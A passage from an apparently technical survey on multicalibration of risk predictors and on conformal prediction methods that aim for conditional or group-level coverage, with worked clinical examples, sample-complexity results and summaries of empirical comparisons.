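for every group S in the collection and every value v that the predictor gives within S. The practical version has a tolerance α. In each group, the average true probability among people with the same prediction must be within α of that prediction, except for at most a share α of the group. The exception covers predicted values that are too rare in the group to check.

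The true probabilities satisfy this definition for any collection, so the requirement is never contradictory. If the collection contained every possible set of inputs, only the true probabilities would satisfy it, and multicalibration would be the same as individual calibration. Multicalibration can be learned from data because it covers only the groups that the chosen class can describe, whereas adversarial-group calibration covers every large group.

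### Correcting one group and one value at a time

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also give an algorithm, which can start from any predictor:

1. Search for a group and a predicted value for which the average outcome differs from the prediction by more than the tolerance.
2. Shift the prediction by that difference for everyone in the group who has that value.
3. Repeat until the search finds nothing.

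Suppose a population has four equally common kinds of patient, and a model predicts a 20% risk for each. The collection contains three groups: everyone, the over-60s and the smokers.

| Patients | True risk | Start | After correction 1 | After correction 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60, non-smoker | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Under 60, smoker | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Over 60, non-smoker | 30% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
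| Over 60, smoker | 70% | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Mean squared distance from true risk | | 0.065 | 0.020 | 0.010 |

The over-60s have an average risk of 50%, so the first correction raises their predictions by 30 points. Smokers who now have a prediction of 50% have an average risk of 70%, so the second correction raises their predictions by 20 points. The over-60s who still have a prediction of 50% are then all non-smokers with a risk of 30%, so their predictions are no longer calibrated. A third correction lowers their prediction by 20 points, after which all four predictions are exact.

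The collection did not include smokers over 60 as a group. The algorithm could still separate them because the first correction had given the over-60s a different prediction from everyone else.

### Why the corrections stop

Since one correction can undo another, the process might seem able to go on forever. It cannot, because every correction brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities on average. Take the people in one group who share the prediction v, and let Q be a person's true probability. If Q − v averages Δ among these people, shifting their prediction by Δ lowers their mean squared distance from the truth by

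E(Q − v)² − E(Q − v − Δ)² = 2Δ² − Δ² = Δ².

If the corrected group makes up a share w of the population, the overall distance falls by wΔ². In the example, the first correction lowers it by 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.045 and the second by 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01.

A predictor that starts at 50% for everyone has a squared distance of at most 0.25. If the algorithm corrects only errors above 0.05 that affect at least 1% of the population, each correction reduces this distance by at least 0.000025, so the algorithm makes at most 10,000 corrections, regardless of the number of groups.

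The analyst has to estimate Δ from outcomes, and if the estimate is off by η, the reduction is Δ² − η² instead of Δ². A correction therefore still helps as long as the estimation error is smaller than the error it corrects. For the same reason, multicalibration requires little loss of accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, for any set of existing predictors, some α-multicalibrated predictor has a mean squared distance from the truth less than 6α above that of the best predictor in the set.

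The search in step 1 is harder. Checking the groups one by one takes time proportional to their number. For large classes, one can instead train a model to find a group with an error, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this is in general as hard as weak agnostic learning. In that problem, the learner must find a rule that does slightly better than chance on noisy labels whenever the class contains a good one. No efficient method is known for many natural classes, although standard learning algorithms often work well in practice.

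### Quantiles and variances

The same approach works for some other properties of the outcome distribution. According to *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* (2025), *The Scope of Multicalibration* (2023) showed that a property can be multicalibrated if and only if it is elicitable. A property is elicitable if some loss has its lowest expected value when the forecaster states the property correctly. The squared score is such a loss for means, and the pinball loss is one for quantiles. To correct a 90% quantile, the algorithm shifts the prediction until 90% of the outcomes in the cell fall below it, and each shift lowers the pinball loss.

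Variance is not elicitable. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two equally common inputs, in which no predictor of variance alone can be calibrated on each input and on both together. The outcome is always 1 at the first input and always 2 at the second, so calibration on each input requires a prediction of zero. But the outcomes that share this prediction then have a variance of 1/4, which is what calibration on both inputs together requires the model to predict.

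The variance of a pooled set is the average variance within its parts plus the variance of their means. The second term is zero if the parts have the same mean. *Moment Multicalibration for Uncertainty Estimation* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2020) therefore predicts the mean and the variance together, and requires both to be right among people in each group who received the same pair of predictions. In the example, the pairs are (1, 0) and (2, 0), so the two inputs are never pooled.

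Their algorithm first fits the means, then treats each squared deviation from the predicted mean as an outcome whose average is the variance. The new variance predictions change which people share the same predicted mean and variance, so the means may need correcting again, which changes the squared deviations. Jung and colleagues prove that alternating between the two converges after a limited number of rounds. The results also give prediction intervals that are valid within each group but wide. A 90% interval extends 3.2 standard deviations on either side of the mean, compared with 1.64 for a normal distribution.

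### The price in data

Theorists usually measure multicalibration error, ε, as the largest calibration error of any group. To compute a group's error, they find the gap between each predicted value and the average outcome among the group members who received that prediction. They then multiply each gap by the share of the whole population that is in the group and received that prediction, and add up the results.

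*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that about ε^(−3) samples are necessary and sufficient for multicalibration, up to logarithmic factors, when the number of groups can grow as a power of 1/ε. The original algorithm needed about ε^(−7) by the same measure. Ordinary calibration needs only about ε^(−2), because a forecaster can estimate the overall average and predict it for every input. A fixed number of groups also needs ε^(−2), since k groups divide the inputs into at most 2ᵏ cells and the forecaster can predict each cell's average. But the number of cells can grow quickly, from 1,024 with ten groups to about a billion with 30.

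The lower bound comes from an example with about 1/ε equally common inputs whose true probabilities rise in small steps. The groups are chosen so that a predictor with low multicalibration error must be accurate on almost every input. Distinguishing probabilities that differ by about ε takes about 1/ε² outcomes per input, or about 1/ε³ in total.

Lu and colleagues extend the result to sequences of k properties where each depends on the earlier ones, as variance depends on the mean. Such a sequence requires about ε^(−(k+2)) samples when k is at least two.

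| What must be calibrated | Samples needed | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities overall, or in a fixed number of groups | ε^(−2) | 4 times |
| Means or quantiles in many groups | ε^(−3) | 8 times |
| Mean and mean absolute deviation in many groups | ε^(−4) | 16 times |
| Mean, variance and skewness in many groups | ε^(−5) | 32 times |

The factor of about eight for multicalibrated probabilities does not grow with the number of features, unlike the factor for local quantile estimates. Extra features usually mean more groups, but the number of groups affects the requirement only through its logarithm.

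However, the measure allows large errors within small groups. A group that makes up 1% of the population can never have an error above 0.01, even if every prediction in it is completely wrong. To guarantee an average gap of at most 0.05 within such a group, ε would have to be 0.0005. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead measure error relative to the size of the group. Their bound on the amount of data needed grows about eightfold when the smallest group is a quarter of the size.

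The first algorithms to reach the ε^(−3) rate gave randomized predictions, so the same patient could receive a different risk estimate on each visit. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, give a deterministic predictor that needs no more data, up to logarithmic factors.

Their algorithm still has to go through the groups one by one. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, considers classes of groups too large for this, where the learner can only call a training routine that returns the group that best fits a set of weighted cases. About d/ε³ samples are then enough, where d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how rich a class is. Going through the groups would take only about 1/ε³ + d/ε² samples. For rich classes, Okoroafor proves that the extra data is unavoidable for any learner that makes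 a reasonable number of calls.

### Measuring the error of a finished predictor

A regulator may want to check a predictor that someone else trained. With a few hundred named groups, the regulator can simply compute each group's error in turn. Okoroafor proves that for large classes of groups, checking can be harder than training. For some classes, an efficient algorithm can learn a multicalibrated predictor, but under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can estimate a given predictor's multicalibration error even to within a small constant factor.

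The difficulty comes from the absolute values in the definition. A group's predictions may be too high at some predicted values and too low at others, and the training routine can find the worst group only if it is told which of the two errors to look for at each value. With 20 predicted values, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations. The learning algorithm avoids searching through them because its guarantee comes from how it constructs the predictor.

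Some checks require less computation. For 20 predicted values, fewer than 80 calls to the routine give an estimate of the error within a factor of about 4.5, apart from sampling error. The swap error, which lets the worst group be different at each predicted value, takes only 40 calls. It is never smaller than the ordinary error, so a low swap error shows that a predictor is multicalibrated. However, a multicalibrated predictor can still have a high swap error.

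Sampling error is a separate problem. In *Measuring multi-calibration*, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) propose a measure that accounts for it without sorting predictions into bins. For each group, they order the cases by predicted probability and find the range of predictions over which the sum of the outcomes differs most from the sum of the predictions. Dividing that difference by the group's size gives the group's error, D. They then multiply D by σ₀/σ, where σ is the standard deviation the group's average outcome would have if the predictions were right, and σ₀ is the same quantity for the whole population. The multicalibration measure is the largest result over all groups.

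Suppose all predictions are close to 50% in a population of 10,000. Even with perfect predictions, D would average about 0.08 in a group of 100 and 0.008 in the whole population, so the maximum of the raw errors would mostly pick out small groups. Scaling makes both figures 0.008. But it also makes a serious error of 0.3 in a group of 100 count the same as an error of 0.03 in the whole population, so the measure reflects the strength of the evidence more than the harm to the group. Even after scaling, taking the maximum over many groups raises the result by chance.

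Guy and colleagues also generate groups automatically, by repeatedly choosing a feature at random and keeping the cases on one side of its median. This helps analysts who cannot name the groups in advance.

### Whether the correction is worth making

A model that minimizes a proper score may already be multicalibrated. If shifting its predictions for some group would lower the loss, and the model is flexible enough to make that shift, good training should already have made it.

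Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested this with more than 45,000 runs of multicalibration algorithms on five tabular, two language and two image data sets. For each data set, they defined 10 to 20 groups by features such as race, sex and age. On most of the tabular data sets, multicalibration did not significantly improve simple neural networks, with mortgage applications as the main exception. Models with poor overall calibration did improve, but isotonic regression, which ignores the groups, often helped them as much.

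The table gives the largest calibration error in any group for MEPS, a US survey of medical care. The last column gives results for a later family of algorithms that treats multicalibration as a two-player game.

| Model | No correction | Isotonic regression | Original algorithm | Game-based algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 | 0.076 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.104 | 0.101 |
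| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.104 | 0.090 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.155 |

With the original algorithm, every model has the same error and accuracy (83.5%). This is probably because Hansen and colleagues let the share of training data held out for the correction go up to 100%, and the setting with the lowest group error left no data to train the model. Only about 17% of the people in MEPS have a positive outcome, so always predicting "no" would be right about 83% of the time. The apparent improvement for decision trees therefore probably came from discarding almost everything the model could have learned.

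The benefits were clearer for images and text, where there was more data. The original algorithm reduced the largest group error in five of six experiments, including from 0.07 to 0.02 for a network that examines tissue slides. Isotonic regression reduced it in four of the six. For a language model that detects toxic comments, isotonic regression did better than the original algorithm, with an error of 0.032 compared with 0.043. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying simple methods like isotonic regression first, because the multicalibration algorithms were very sensitive to their settings.

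One of these settings is how coarsely to round the predictions. The original algorithm sorts predictions into bins at every step, and narrow bins leave too few cases in each. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) avoids the bins by training boosted decision trees on the features plus the model's current prediction. A tree can split on both, so it can find a group and a range of predictions that need correcting. The method repeats this with the new predictions until the loss on held-out data stops falling.

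On 11 tabular data sets, MCGrad reduced the multicalibration error of a logistic regression, measured over a large set of automatically generated groups, by an average of 56%. Isotonic regression reduced it by an average of 10%, and the original algorithm by 1%. At Meta, 24 of 27 models in live use did significantly better with MCGrad than with Platt scaling, which corrects probabilities with a single S-shaped curve.

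These results conflict with the earlier study less than they seem to. On the two smallest data sets, with 11,000 and 30,000 cases, MCGrad reduced the error by only 3% and 4%. It also improved how well the predictions ranked cases, which suggests that the trees learned patterns that logistic regression could not represent. A better original model might therefore have achieved some of the same gain. The tests at Meta are stronger evidence on whether MCGrad adds more than a better model would, because the models there were already boosted trees.

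Partly motivated by Hansen and colleagues' results, Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) give a theoretical basis for this approach in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*. They analyse a version that minimizes squared error, stops when another round would not lower it by more than a set amount, and rounds the predictions only at the end. If the models used in each round can shift predictions for any group within any bin, the rounded predictor is multicalibrated, because otherwise another shift would have lowered the error enough for the algorithm to continue.

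The paper proves that the final rounding is necessary in general. A model could predict 50.001% for people who will have the outcome and 49.999% for those who won't. These predictions are almost the same as 50% for everyone, but neither value is calibrated. Rounding once also lets the analyst choose the bins after training. It does not remove the need for extra data, because the models in each round must be more flexible. The paper explains why the method can work, but it has no experiments to show when the method is better than isotonic regression.

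### Calibrated groups and wrong probabilities

Someone who receives a multicalibrated risk of 30% can interpret it as the average risk among people with the same prediction in any of the groups they belong to. Jung and colleagues give the example of women of Sephardic Jewish descent with a family history of diabetes. An average over such a group is far more specific than an average over all patients, but it can still be wrong for the individual.

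Suppose each patient's record contains five independent yes-or-no features, each evenly split, and the collection contains every group defined by fixing the values of at most four features. There are 211 such groups, and the smallest makes up a sixteenth of the population. The true risk is 50% for patients with an even number of yeses and 10% for the rest. Every group contains both kinds of patient in equal numbers, so predicting 30% for everyone is exactly multicalibrated. Yet this prediction is wrong by 20 percentage points for every patient, even though it is calibrated on all 31 groups to which each patient belongs.

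Adding the groups defined by all five features would reveal the error. But 30 such features have about a billion complete combinations, few of which would contain enough patients to check. Hansen and colleagues point out that one can nearly always construct a group on which an imperfect predictor fails, for example by collecting the cases it gets wrong. Requiring calibration on groups like these could amount to requiring perfect predictions.

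When each record in a population has one fixed outcome, the true probabilities are all 0 or 1. If 30% of the outcomes are yes and they are scattered at random, a prediction of 30% for everyone can be calibrated in every large group defined by a simple rule, but it is wrong for every individual.

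## Making conformal intervals adapt to the input

Split conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage for any model, but in its basic form it adds the same margin to every prediction. *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications* (Min, Peng and Zou, 2026) describes two ways to get closer to conditional coverage. One changes the conformity score so that errors at easy and difficult inputs become comparable. The other keeps the score but gives more weight to past errors at inputs close to the new one.

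### Scores that account for difficulty

The ranking argument behind the marginal guarantee works for any score that the analyst fixes before using the calibration cases. The score can therefore be the absolute error divided by the typical error size that a second model predicts for each input. If the method selects a cutoff score of 2, the interval extends twice the predicted error size on either side of the prediction.

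In the earlier example where Y is uniform on [0, x], basic split conformal prediction has 100% coverage at small inputs and 59% at x = 1. Using the error divided by x as the score gives the same score distribution at every input, with 90% of scores below 0.45. The interval then runs from 0.05x to 0.95x, which covers exactly 90% of outcomes at every x.

Dividing by the spread makes the errors equally large on average across inputs, but it doesn't give their distributions the same shape. If the errors at an input are uniform, 90% of them are smaller in absolute size than 1.8 times their mean absolute size. For normal errors the multiple is 2.06, so no single threshold gives 90% coverage in both cases.

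Conformalized quantile regression, which Romano, Patterson and Candès proposed in 2019, avoids this problem by estimating the quantiles directly:

1. Fit the 5% and 95% quantiles of the outcome by minimizing the pinball loss on the training data.
2. For each calibration case, compute how far the outcome lies outside the fitted interval. If it lies inside, the score is minus the distance to the nearer end.
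3. Take the score at the usual conformal position and call it c.
4. For a new input, move both ends of the fitted interval outwards by c. If c is negative, the interval shrinks.

Another option is to estimate the whole distribution of errors at each input. Distributional conformal prediction (Chernozhukov et al., 2021) scores an error by where it falls in that distribution. An error larger than 96% of those predicted might score 0.96. If the estimated distribution is right, these scores are uniform at every input, for the same reason as in the uniform check.

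### What a single correction leaves wrong

Each of these methods estimates how uncertainty varies between inputs, then applies the same correction to every input. This correction guarantees marginal coverage, but it can leave local errors or create new ones.

Suppose half of a clinic's patients are easy to predict, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1, and half are difficult, with a standard deviation of 4. The correct 90% margins are 1.64 for the easy patients and 6.58 for the difficult ones, but the fitted margins are 20% too narrow for both.

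| Method | Easy: margin | Easy: coverage | Difficult: margin | Difficult: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted quantiles, no correction | 1.32 | 81% | 5.26 | 81% |
| Same margin for everyone | 5.13 | 100% | 5.13 | 80% |
| Conformalized quantile regression (adds 0.59) | 1.91 | 94% | 5.85 | 86% |
| Error divided by predicted spread (multiplies by 1.25) | 1.64 | 90% | 6.58 | 90% |

Conformalized quantile regression adds the same amount to both margins, which is too much for easy patients and too little for difficult ones. Dividing by the spread corrects both margins exactly, because both were off by the same factor. A score based on an estimated distribution would also work here. It would use the model's 96% interval as the 90% interval.

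Neither kind of correction works if the fitted margins are 20% too narrow for easy patients and 20% too wide for difficult ones. Adding a constant gives coverage of about 85% for easy patients and 95% for difficult ones, and multiplying by a constant gives 84% and 96%. Marginal coverage is 90% in both cases, so the clinic would have to compare coverage between the two types of patient to notice the problem.

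### Weighting nearby errors

The second approach estimates the margin from the errors of similar past cases. The simplest version uses a kernel to weight each past error by how close its input is to the new one, then takes the weighted 90% quantile as the margin. The method also gives the new case a weight and treats its unknown error as infinite, which serves the same purpose as the extra 1 in the split conformal formula.

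This simple version does not guarantee marginal coverage. Suppose a clinic divides patients into five age bands of equal width. The third band contains 84% of patients, and their errors are always 1. The second and fourth bands contain 8% each, and their errors are always 10. The other two bands are empty. The kernel gives a weight of 1 to cases in the same or a neighbouring band, and 0 to the rest.

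For a new patient in the second band, 84 of every 92 cases in the neighbourhood come from the third band. About 91% of the weighted errors are therefore 1, so the method chooses a margin of 1 and the interval misses the outcome. The same happens in the fourth band. Overall coverage is 84% regardless of how much data the clinic has, because patients in the third band belong to every patient's neighbourhood and their small errors count too often.

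Guan's localized conformal prediction (2023) corrects this by ranking each past error within its own neighbourhood and then taking an ordinary conformal quantile of the ranks. If this quantile is 0.93, the margin for the new patient is roughly the weighted 93% quantile of nearby errors. Every case, old or new, goes through the same calculation, so the ranking argument applies again.

Hore and Barber's randomized version (2025) keeps the simple weighted quantile but changes the centre of the neighbourhood. It draws a random point near the new input, with the kernel as the probability density, and weights all cases by their closeness to that point. For a patient in the second age band, the centre is equally likely to be in the first, second or third band:

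- If it is in the first, all the neighbours come from the second band, so the margin is 10.
- If it is in the second, the neighbourhood is the same as before, so the margin is 1.
- If it is in the third, the neighbourhood includes everyone. Since 16% of errors are 10, the margin is 10.

The method therefore covers two thirds of patients in the second and fourth bands and everyone in the third, or about 95% overall.

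Choosing the centre at random makes the new case comparable to the past cases. In the simple version, the new case is always at the exact centre of its neighbourhood, while the past cases are scattered around it. When the centre is random, the new case also lies somewhere around it. Given the centre, the new case follows the population distribution weighted by closeness to that point, and the method weights past cases in the same way. The drawback is that the same patient could receive different intervals on different runs.

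### How many neighbours an interval needs

A finite 90% interval normally requires at least nine past cases, and a 95% interval requires at least 19. Each neighbourhood must now meet that minimum separately. If the cases have unequal weights, the combined weight of the past cases must be at least nine times the new case's weight for a 90% interval, or 19 times for a 95% interval.

These numbers are small, but neighbours are rare when there are many features. In the earlier example, where features are evenly spread and a neighbour must be within 0.1 on each one, an average of nine neighbours requires about 28,000 cases with five features and 88 million with ten. Even with that much data, nearly half of neighbourhoods would contain fewer than nine cases. A wider window or a fixed number of nearest neighbours keeps the interval finite, but may include cases with a different error distribution.

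Bugni, Canay and Kim (2026), in *Approximating an Ideal Experiment with Induced Order Statistics*, calculate how much coverage this can cost. Their method takes the outcomes of the k past cases nearest to x and measures each one's distance from the model's prediction at x. It then applies the usual conformal rule to those k distances. The name "induced order statistics" refers to outcomes selected by the order of their inputs. The proof has three steps:

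1. Let r be the distance from x to the next-nearest case, number k + 1. Given r, the k selected outcomes behave like independent draws from the distribution of outcomes within distance r of x.
2. If the new outcome also came from this distribution, the ranking argument would give coverage of at least 1 − α.
3. The new outcome actually comes from the distribution at x itself. Coverage can therefore fall by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event.

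In the uniform example at x = 1, the nearest 99 of 1,000 cases lie within about 0.1 of x. The total variation distance is then about 0.05, so a 90% interval has at least 85% coverage. If the model predicts the correct mean, actual coverage is about 86%.

The distance is unknown for real data, so Bugni and colleagues bound it by assuming local regularity. The inputs must be continuous, with a positive and smoothly varying density near x. The square root of the outcome's density must also change almost linearly over short distances in x. Under these assumptions, coverage at x is at least 1 − α minus a term of order (k/n)^(1/d), where n is the number of calibration cases and d the number of features. This also holds at the edge of the data. The bound is one-sided, so intervals can still be too wide.

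If k stays fixed, halving this term takes 32 times as much data with five features and 1,024 times as much with ten. The constant that multiplies it depends on x and is unknown, so a clinic cannot use the theorem to calculate coverage for a particular patient.

With a fixed k, the true coverage also varies from one calibration set to another, a drawback that the coverage bound does not show because it averages over calibration sets. With nine neighbours, the true coverage of a 90% interval would have a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, even if all nine had exactly the new patient's features. With 99 such neighbours, the standard deviation would be 3 points.

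### When coverage becomes conditional

Min and colleagues split the coverage error at an input x into three parts. The first comes from estimating the score, and the second from the limited number of calibration cases. The third arises when the method's threshold differs from the score's true 90% quantile at x, and it remains even with unlimited data and a perfectly estimated score.

The mismatch usually remains with the basic absolute-error score if errors are larger at some inputs than at others. The table shows how the adaptive methods reduce it, where δ is the error in the fitted quantiles or distribution and h is the kernel's bandwidth. The rates leave out logarithmic factors and assume that the scores are bounded and have well-behaved distributions.

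| Method | Order of the coverage error at x | What must happen as data grow |
|---|---|---|
| Conformalized quantile regression | δ + n^(−1/2) | The fitted quantiles approach the true ones |
| Distributional conformal prediction | δ + n^(−1/2) | The fitted distribution approaches the true one |
| Localized, Guan's or randomized | (nhᵈ)^(−1/2) + h | The bandwidth shrinks, but neighbourhoods still gain cases |

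The first two methods depend on how well the model learns. A linear quantile model that cannot represent the true quantiles will have the wrong coverage at some inputs no matter how much it is trained. Localized methods do not need a correct model of the uncertainty, but they need the error distribution to vary smoothly. With the best bandwidth, their coverage error shrinks at the rate n^(−1/(d+2)), the same as the typical error of the local quantile estimates described earlier.

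Simulations in the same paper show how this matters at ordinary sample sizes. They used ten features, 1,000 training cases and 500 calibration cases, with noise that depended on the features in three different ways. The quantile methods in the table predict the 90% quantile of the absolute error, then add a single correction. Each figure is the absolute difference between an input's average coverage over 50 runs and the 90% target, averaged across test inputs.

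| Method | Noise pattern 1 | Noise pattern 2 | Noise pattern 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same margin everywhere | 0.104 | 0.062 | 0.034 |
| Localized (Guan) | 0.102 | 0.056 | 0.032 |
| Fitted error quantile, linear model | 0.103 | 0.063 | 0.035 |
| Fitted error quantile, random forest | 0.098 | 0.030 | 0.017 |
| Fitted error quantile, LightGBM | 0.097 | 0.039 | 0.014 |

Localization reduced the error by at most a tenth, as expected with ten features and 500 cases. The random forest halved the error in the second and third patterns, while the linear model did not help. No method reduced the error much in the first pattern, even though marginal coverage was close to 90% throughout.

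Because the choice of score matters so much, Min and colleagues also propose a criterion for it, which favours the score whose misses are hardest to predict from nearby inputs. To preserve marginal coverage, the method repeats the selection for each candidate value of the new outcome and treats the new case like the old ones.

### Conditioning on the model's prediction

Van der Laan and Alaa (2024), in *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction*, avoid the problem of many features by conditioning on a single number, the model's prediction. They aim for 90% coverage among cases that receive the same prediction, and they also correct the prediction so that it matches the average outcome among those cases. For a new input x, the method works as follows:

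1. Choose a candidate outcome y and add the case (x, y) to the calibration set.
2. Fit an isotonic regression of the outcomes on the model's predictions. Because the fit is a step function, many cases share each corrected prediction.
3. Find the 90% quantile of the absolute errors among cases with the same corrected prediction as the new case.
4. Keep y if its own error is no larger than that quantile.
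5. Repeat for other candidates and report all those kept.

If the data are exchangeable, coverage given the corrected prediction is at least 90% for any distribution. Under mild conditions, the average deviation from 90% is at most of order n^(−2/3), up to logarithmic factors, and this rate does not depend on the number of features.

This guarantee applies to the corrected prediction computed using the true outcome, which is unknown when the prediction is made. The method therefore computes a corrected prediction for each candidate outcome, and the user knows only that the right one is among them. The range of these predictions narrows quickly as the calibration set grows.

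Whether this approximates conditional coverage depends on how the spread of outcomes relates to their mean. In the uniform example, x can be determined from an accurate prediction of x/2, so coverage given the prediction is also coverage given the input. But if the clinic's easy and difficult patients have the same predicted outcome, the method pools their errors. Both types then get a margin of 5.13, which gives 100% coverage for easy patients and 80% for difficult ones.

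Van der Laan and Alaa tested the method on medical-survey data from 15,656 people, where the spread of outcomes depended mainly on their mean, a condition that favours the method. When they started from a model that systematically overestimated how much people used medical services, the method corrected the bias and produced the narrowest intervals in the comparison.

### Comparisons on real data

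Braun and colleagues compared conformal methods on 12 regression data sets, six with one outcome per case and six with several. They used 60% of each data set for training, 10% for calibration and 30% for testing. They measured deviation from conditional coverage with L1-ERT, which estimates a lower bound on the average gap between coverage at each input and the 90% target.

The table shows average results for six of the methods. Widths are relative to those of intervals with the same margin for every input. The highest-density method includes every outcome whose estimated density exceeds a threshold shared by all inputs. C-PCP measures how far an outcome is from a set of simulated outcomes, then ranks that distance among the distances of further simulated outcomes.

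| Method | Deviation, one outcome | Relative width, one outcome | Deviation, several outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same margin everywhere | 0.072 | 1.00 | 0.070 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 0.054 | 0.97 | 0.060 |
| Error divided by predicted spread | 0.028 | 0.99 | 0.052 |
| Position in estimated distribution | 0.042 | 1.13 | 0.052 |
| Highest density | 0.044 | 0.90 | 0.061 |
| C-PCP | 0.037 | 1.29 | 0.078 |

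Braun and colleagues conclude that better conditional coverage often requires larger prediction sets. On the data sets with one outcome, for example, C-PCP halved the deviation but made the prediction sets 29% larger. Its high average on the data sets with several outcomes comes largely from two data sets where its results varied greatly between runs.

Dividing errors by the predicted spread is an exception to the trade-off, because it had the lowest deviation in the one-outcome table with almost no change in width. This score may not always be better than conformalized quantile regression, because the methods used different fitted models and the comparison also reflects how well each model learned. The gain also varied widely between data sets. Dividing by the spread reduced the deviation from 0.098 to 0.014 on bank8FM, but only from 0.053 to 0.047 on sulfur. The benchmark did not include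 localized methods.

Colombo did include one in a comparison of four methods on two regression and two classification data sets, with a 95% coverage target. The other three were basic split conformal prediction, a method that divides errors by the predicted spread, and conformalized quantile regression. For the classification tasks, a method for label sets replaced conformalized quantile regression. Colombo compared the methods by the estimated variance of their coverage across inputs.

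The differences were small. On data about crime in US communities, the estimates ranged from 0.007 for conformalized quantile regression to 0.010 for the localized method. On measurements of aerofoil noise, they ranged from 0.012 to 0.015, and conformalized quantile regression had the highest value even though its intervals were 48% wider than the basic method's. As explained earlier, estimates of this size could be mostly sampling noise, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether the methods perform alike.

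They differed more clearly in marginal coverage. The localized method's average coverage was below the 95% target on all four data sets, ranging from 93.0% to 94.1%. The shortfall was largest on CIFAR-10 photographs, which the method compared using 80 features. Weighting by closeness can cause this kind of error without a correction like Guan's or a random centre.

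## Guaranteeing coverage over chosen groups and shifts

The adaptive methods above guarantee coverage on average over all inputs, but they approach the target coverage at each input only under further assumptions. A stronger guarantee is possible if the analyst can specify in advance which groups or population shifts matter.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, start from an equivalence. Let Z be 1 if the interval contains the outcome and 0 if it does not. Coverage is exactly 1 − α at almost every input if and only if

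E[f(X)(Z − (1 − α))] = 0 for every function f.

Let e(x) be the coverage error at input x. If e is zero at every input, the average of f(X)e(X) is zero for any weighting f. Conversely, if that average is zero for every f, it is zero for f = e. Then e(X)² averages zero, so e must be zero at almost every input.

Each f weights the inputs. Setting f to 1 everywhere gives marginal coverage, and setting it to 1 for patients under 25 and 0 for the rest gives coverage among the under-25s. A non-negative f also describes a covariate shift, which changes how common each kind of input is but not the distribution of outcomes at a given input. If f is the patient's age, the condition requires correct coverage in a population where the ratio of 80-year-olds to 40-year-olds has doubled.

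No informative method can meet the condition for every function f without assumptions, but several can meet it for every f in a limited class. Multicalibration places a similar limit on the calibration requirement for predicted probabilities.

### Disjoint groups

If the groups do not overlap, the analyst can run split conformal prediction separately in each, as in the earlier example with blood types. Vovk and colleagues proposed this in 2003 as Mondrian conformal prediction, named after Piet Mondrian's paintings of separate rectangles. The groups can also depend on the outcome. For example, a model that predicts diagnoses can have a separate threshold for each diagnosis and include in the prediction set every diagnosis whose score is below its threshold.

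Overlapping groups must first be split into non-overlapping cells. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 cells. A finite 90% interval needs at least nine past errors in each cell, which takes 9,216 cases even if they are spread evenly.

### The largest margin among a patient's groups

Barber and colleagues allow groups to overlap. Their method computes a conformal margin within every listed group with enough calibration cases, and gives each new patient the largest margin among the groups they belong to. Coverage is then at least 1 − α in every listed group that makes up at least a fraction δ of the population.

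Whether the intervals are narrow enough to be useful depends on the VC dimension of the list, the largest number of points that its groups can divide in every possible way. Balls in d dimensions have a VC dimension of d + 1. If the groups can divide almost any 2n + 2 points in every way, where n is the sample size, no method with this guarantee for exchangeable data can give substantially narrower intervals than a method that guarantees only marginal coverage at a stricter level. If the VC dimension is well below δn/log²(n), the margins are close to those that the same rule would give if the distribution were known. This last condition is hard to meet. With ten features, balls have a VC dimension of 11, while δn/log²(n) is only about 12 for 10,000 calibration cases and δ = 0.1. Barber and colleagues leave open how to find the largest margin efficiently when the list contains every ball.

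Taking the largest margin can make intervals wider than necessary even with three groups. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of patient, whose errors are normally distributed with the standard deviations in the table below. The groups are everyone, the over-60s and the smokers. The table also gives the 90% margin for each kind of patient, assuming plenty of data, followed by its coverage.

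| Patients | Standard deviation | Same margin for all | Largest group margin | Regression on groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60, non-smoker | 1 | 3.51 (100%) | 3.51 (100%) | 1.64 (90%) |
| Under 60, smoker | 2 | 3.51 (92%) | 4.18 (96%) | 3.29 (90%) |
| Over 60, non-smoker | 2 | 3.51 (92%) | 4.18 (96%) | 3.29 (90%) |
| Over 60, smoker | 3 | 3.51 (76%) | 4.18 (84%) | 4.93 (90%) |
| Average margin | | 3.51 | 4.01 | 3.29 |

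A single margin covers only 84% of outcomes among the over-60s and among the smokers. Using the largest margin raises coverage in both groups to 90%, but it also raises overall coverage to 94%.

### Regression on group membership

The last column shows a method that Jung, Noarov and colleagues proposed in 2023. The margin is a sum of one amount for everyone, another added for people over 60 and a third added for smokers. The method chooses these amounts by minimizing the pinball loss on the calibration scores.

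Raising the margin slightly for everyone in a group adds α to the loss for each score below the margin and subtracts 1 − α for each score above it. At the minimum these changes balance, so a share α of the group's scores lie above the margin, ignoring any exactly on it. This holds for every group at once, even when groups overlap. In the example, the method also achieves 90% coverage for each kind of patient, because the correct margins happen to be sums of this form.

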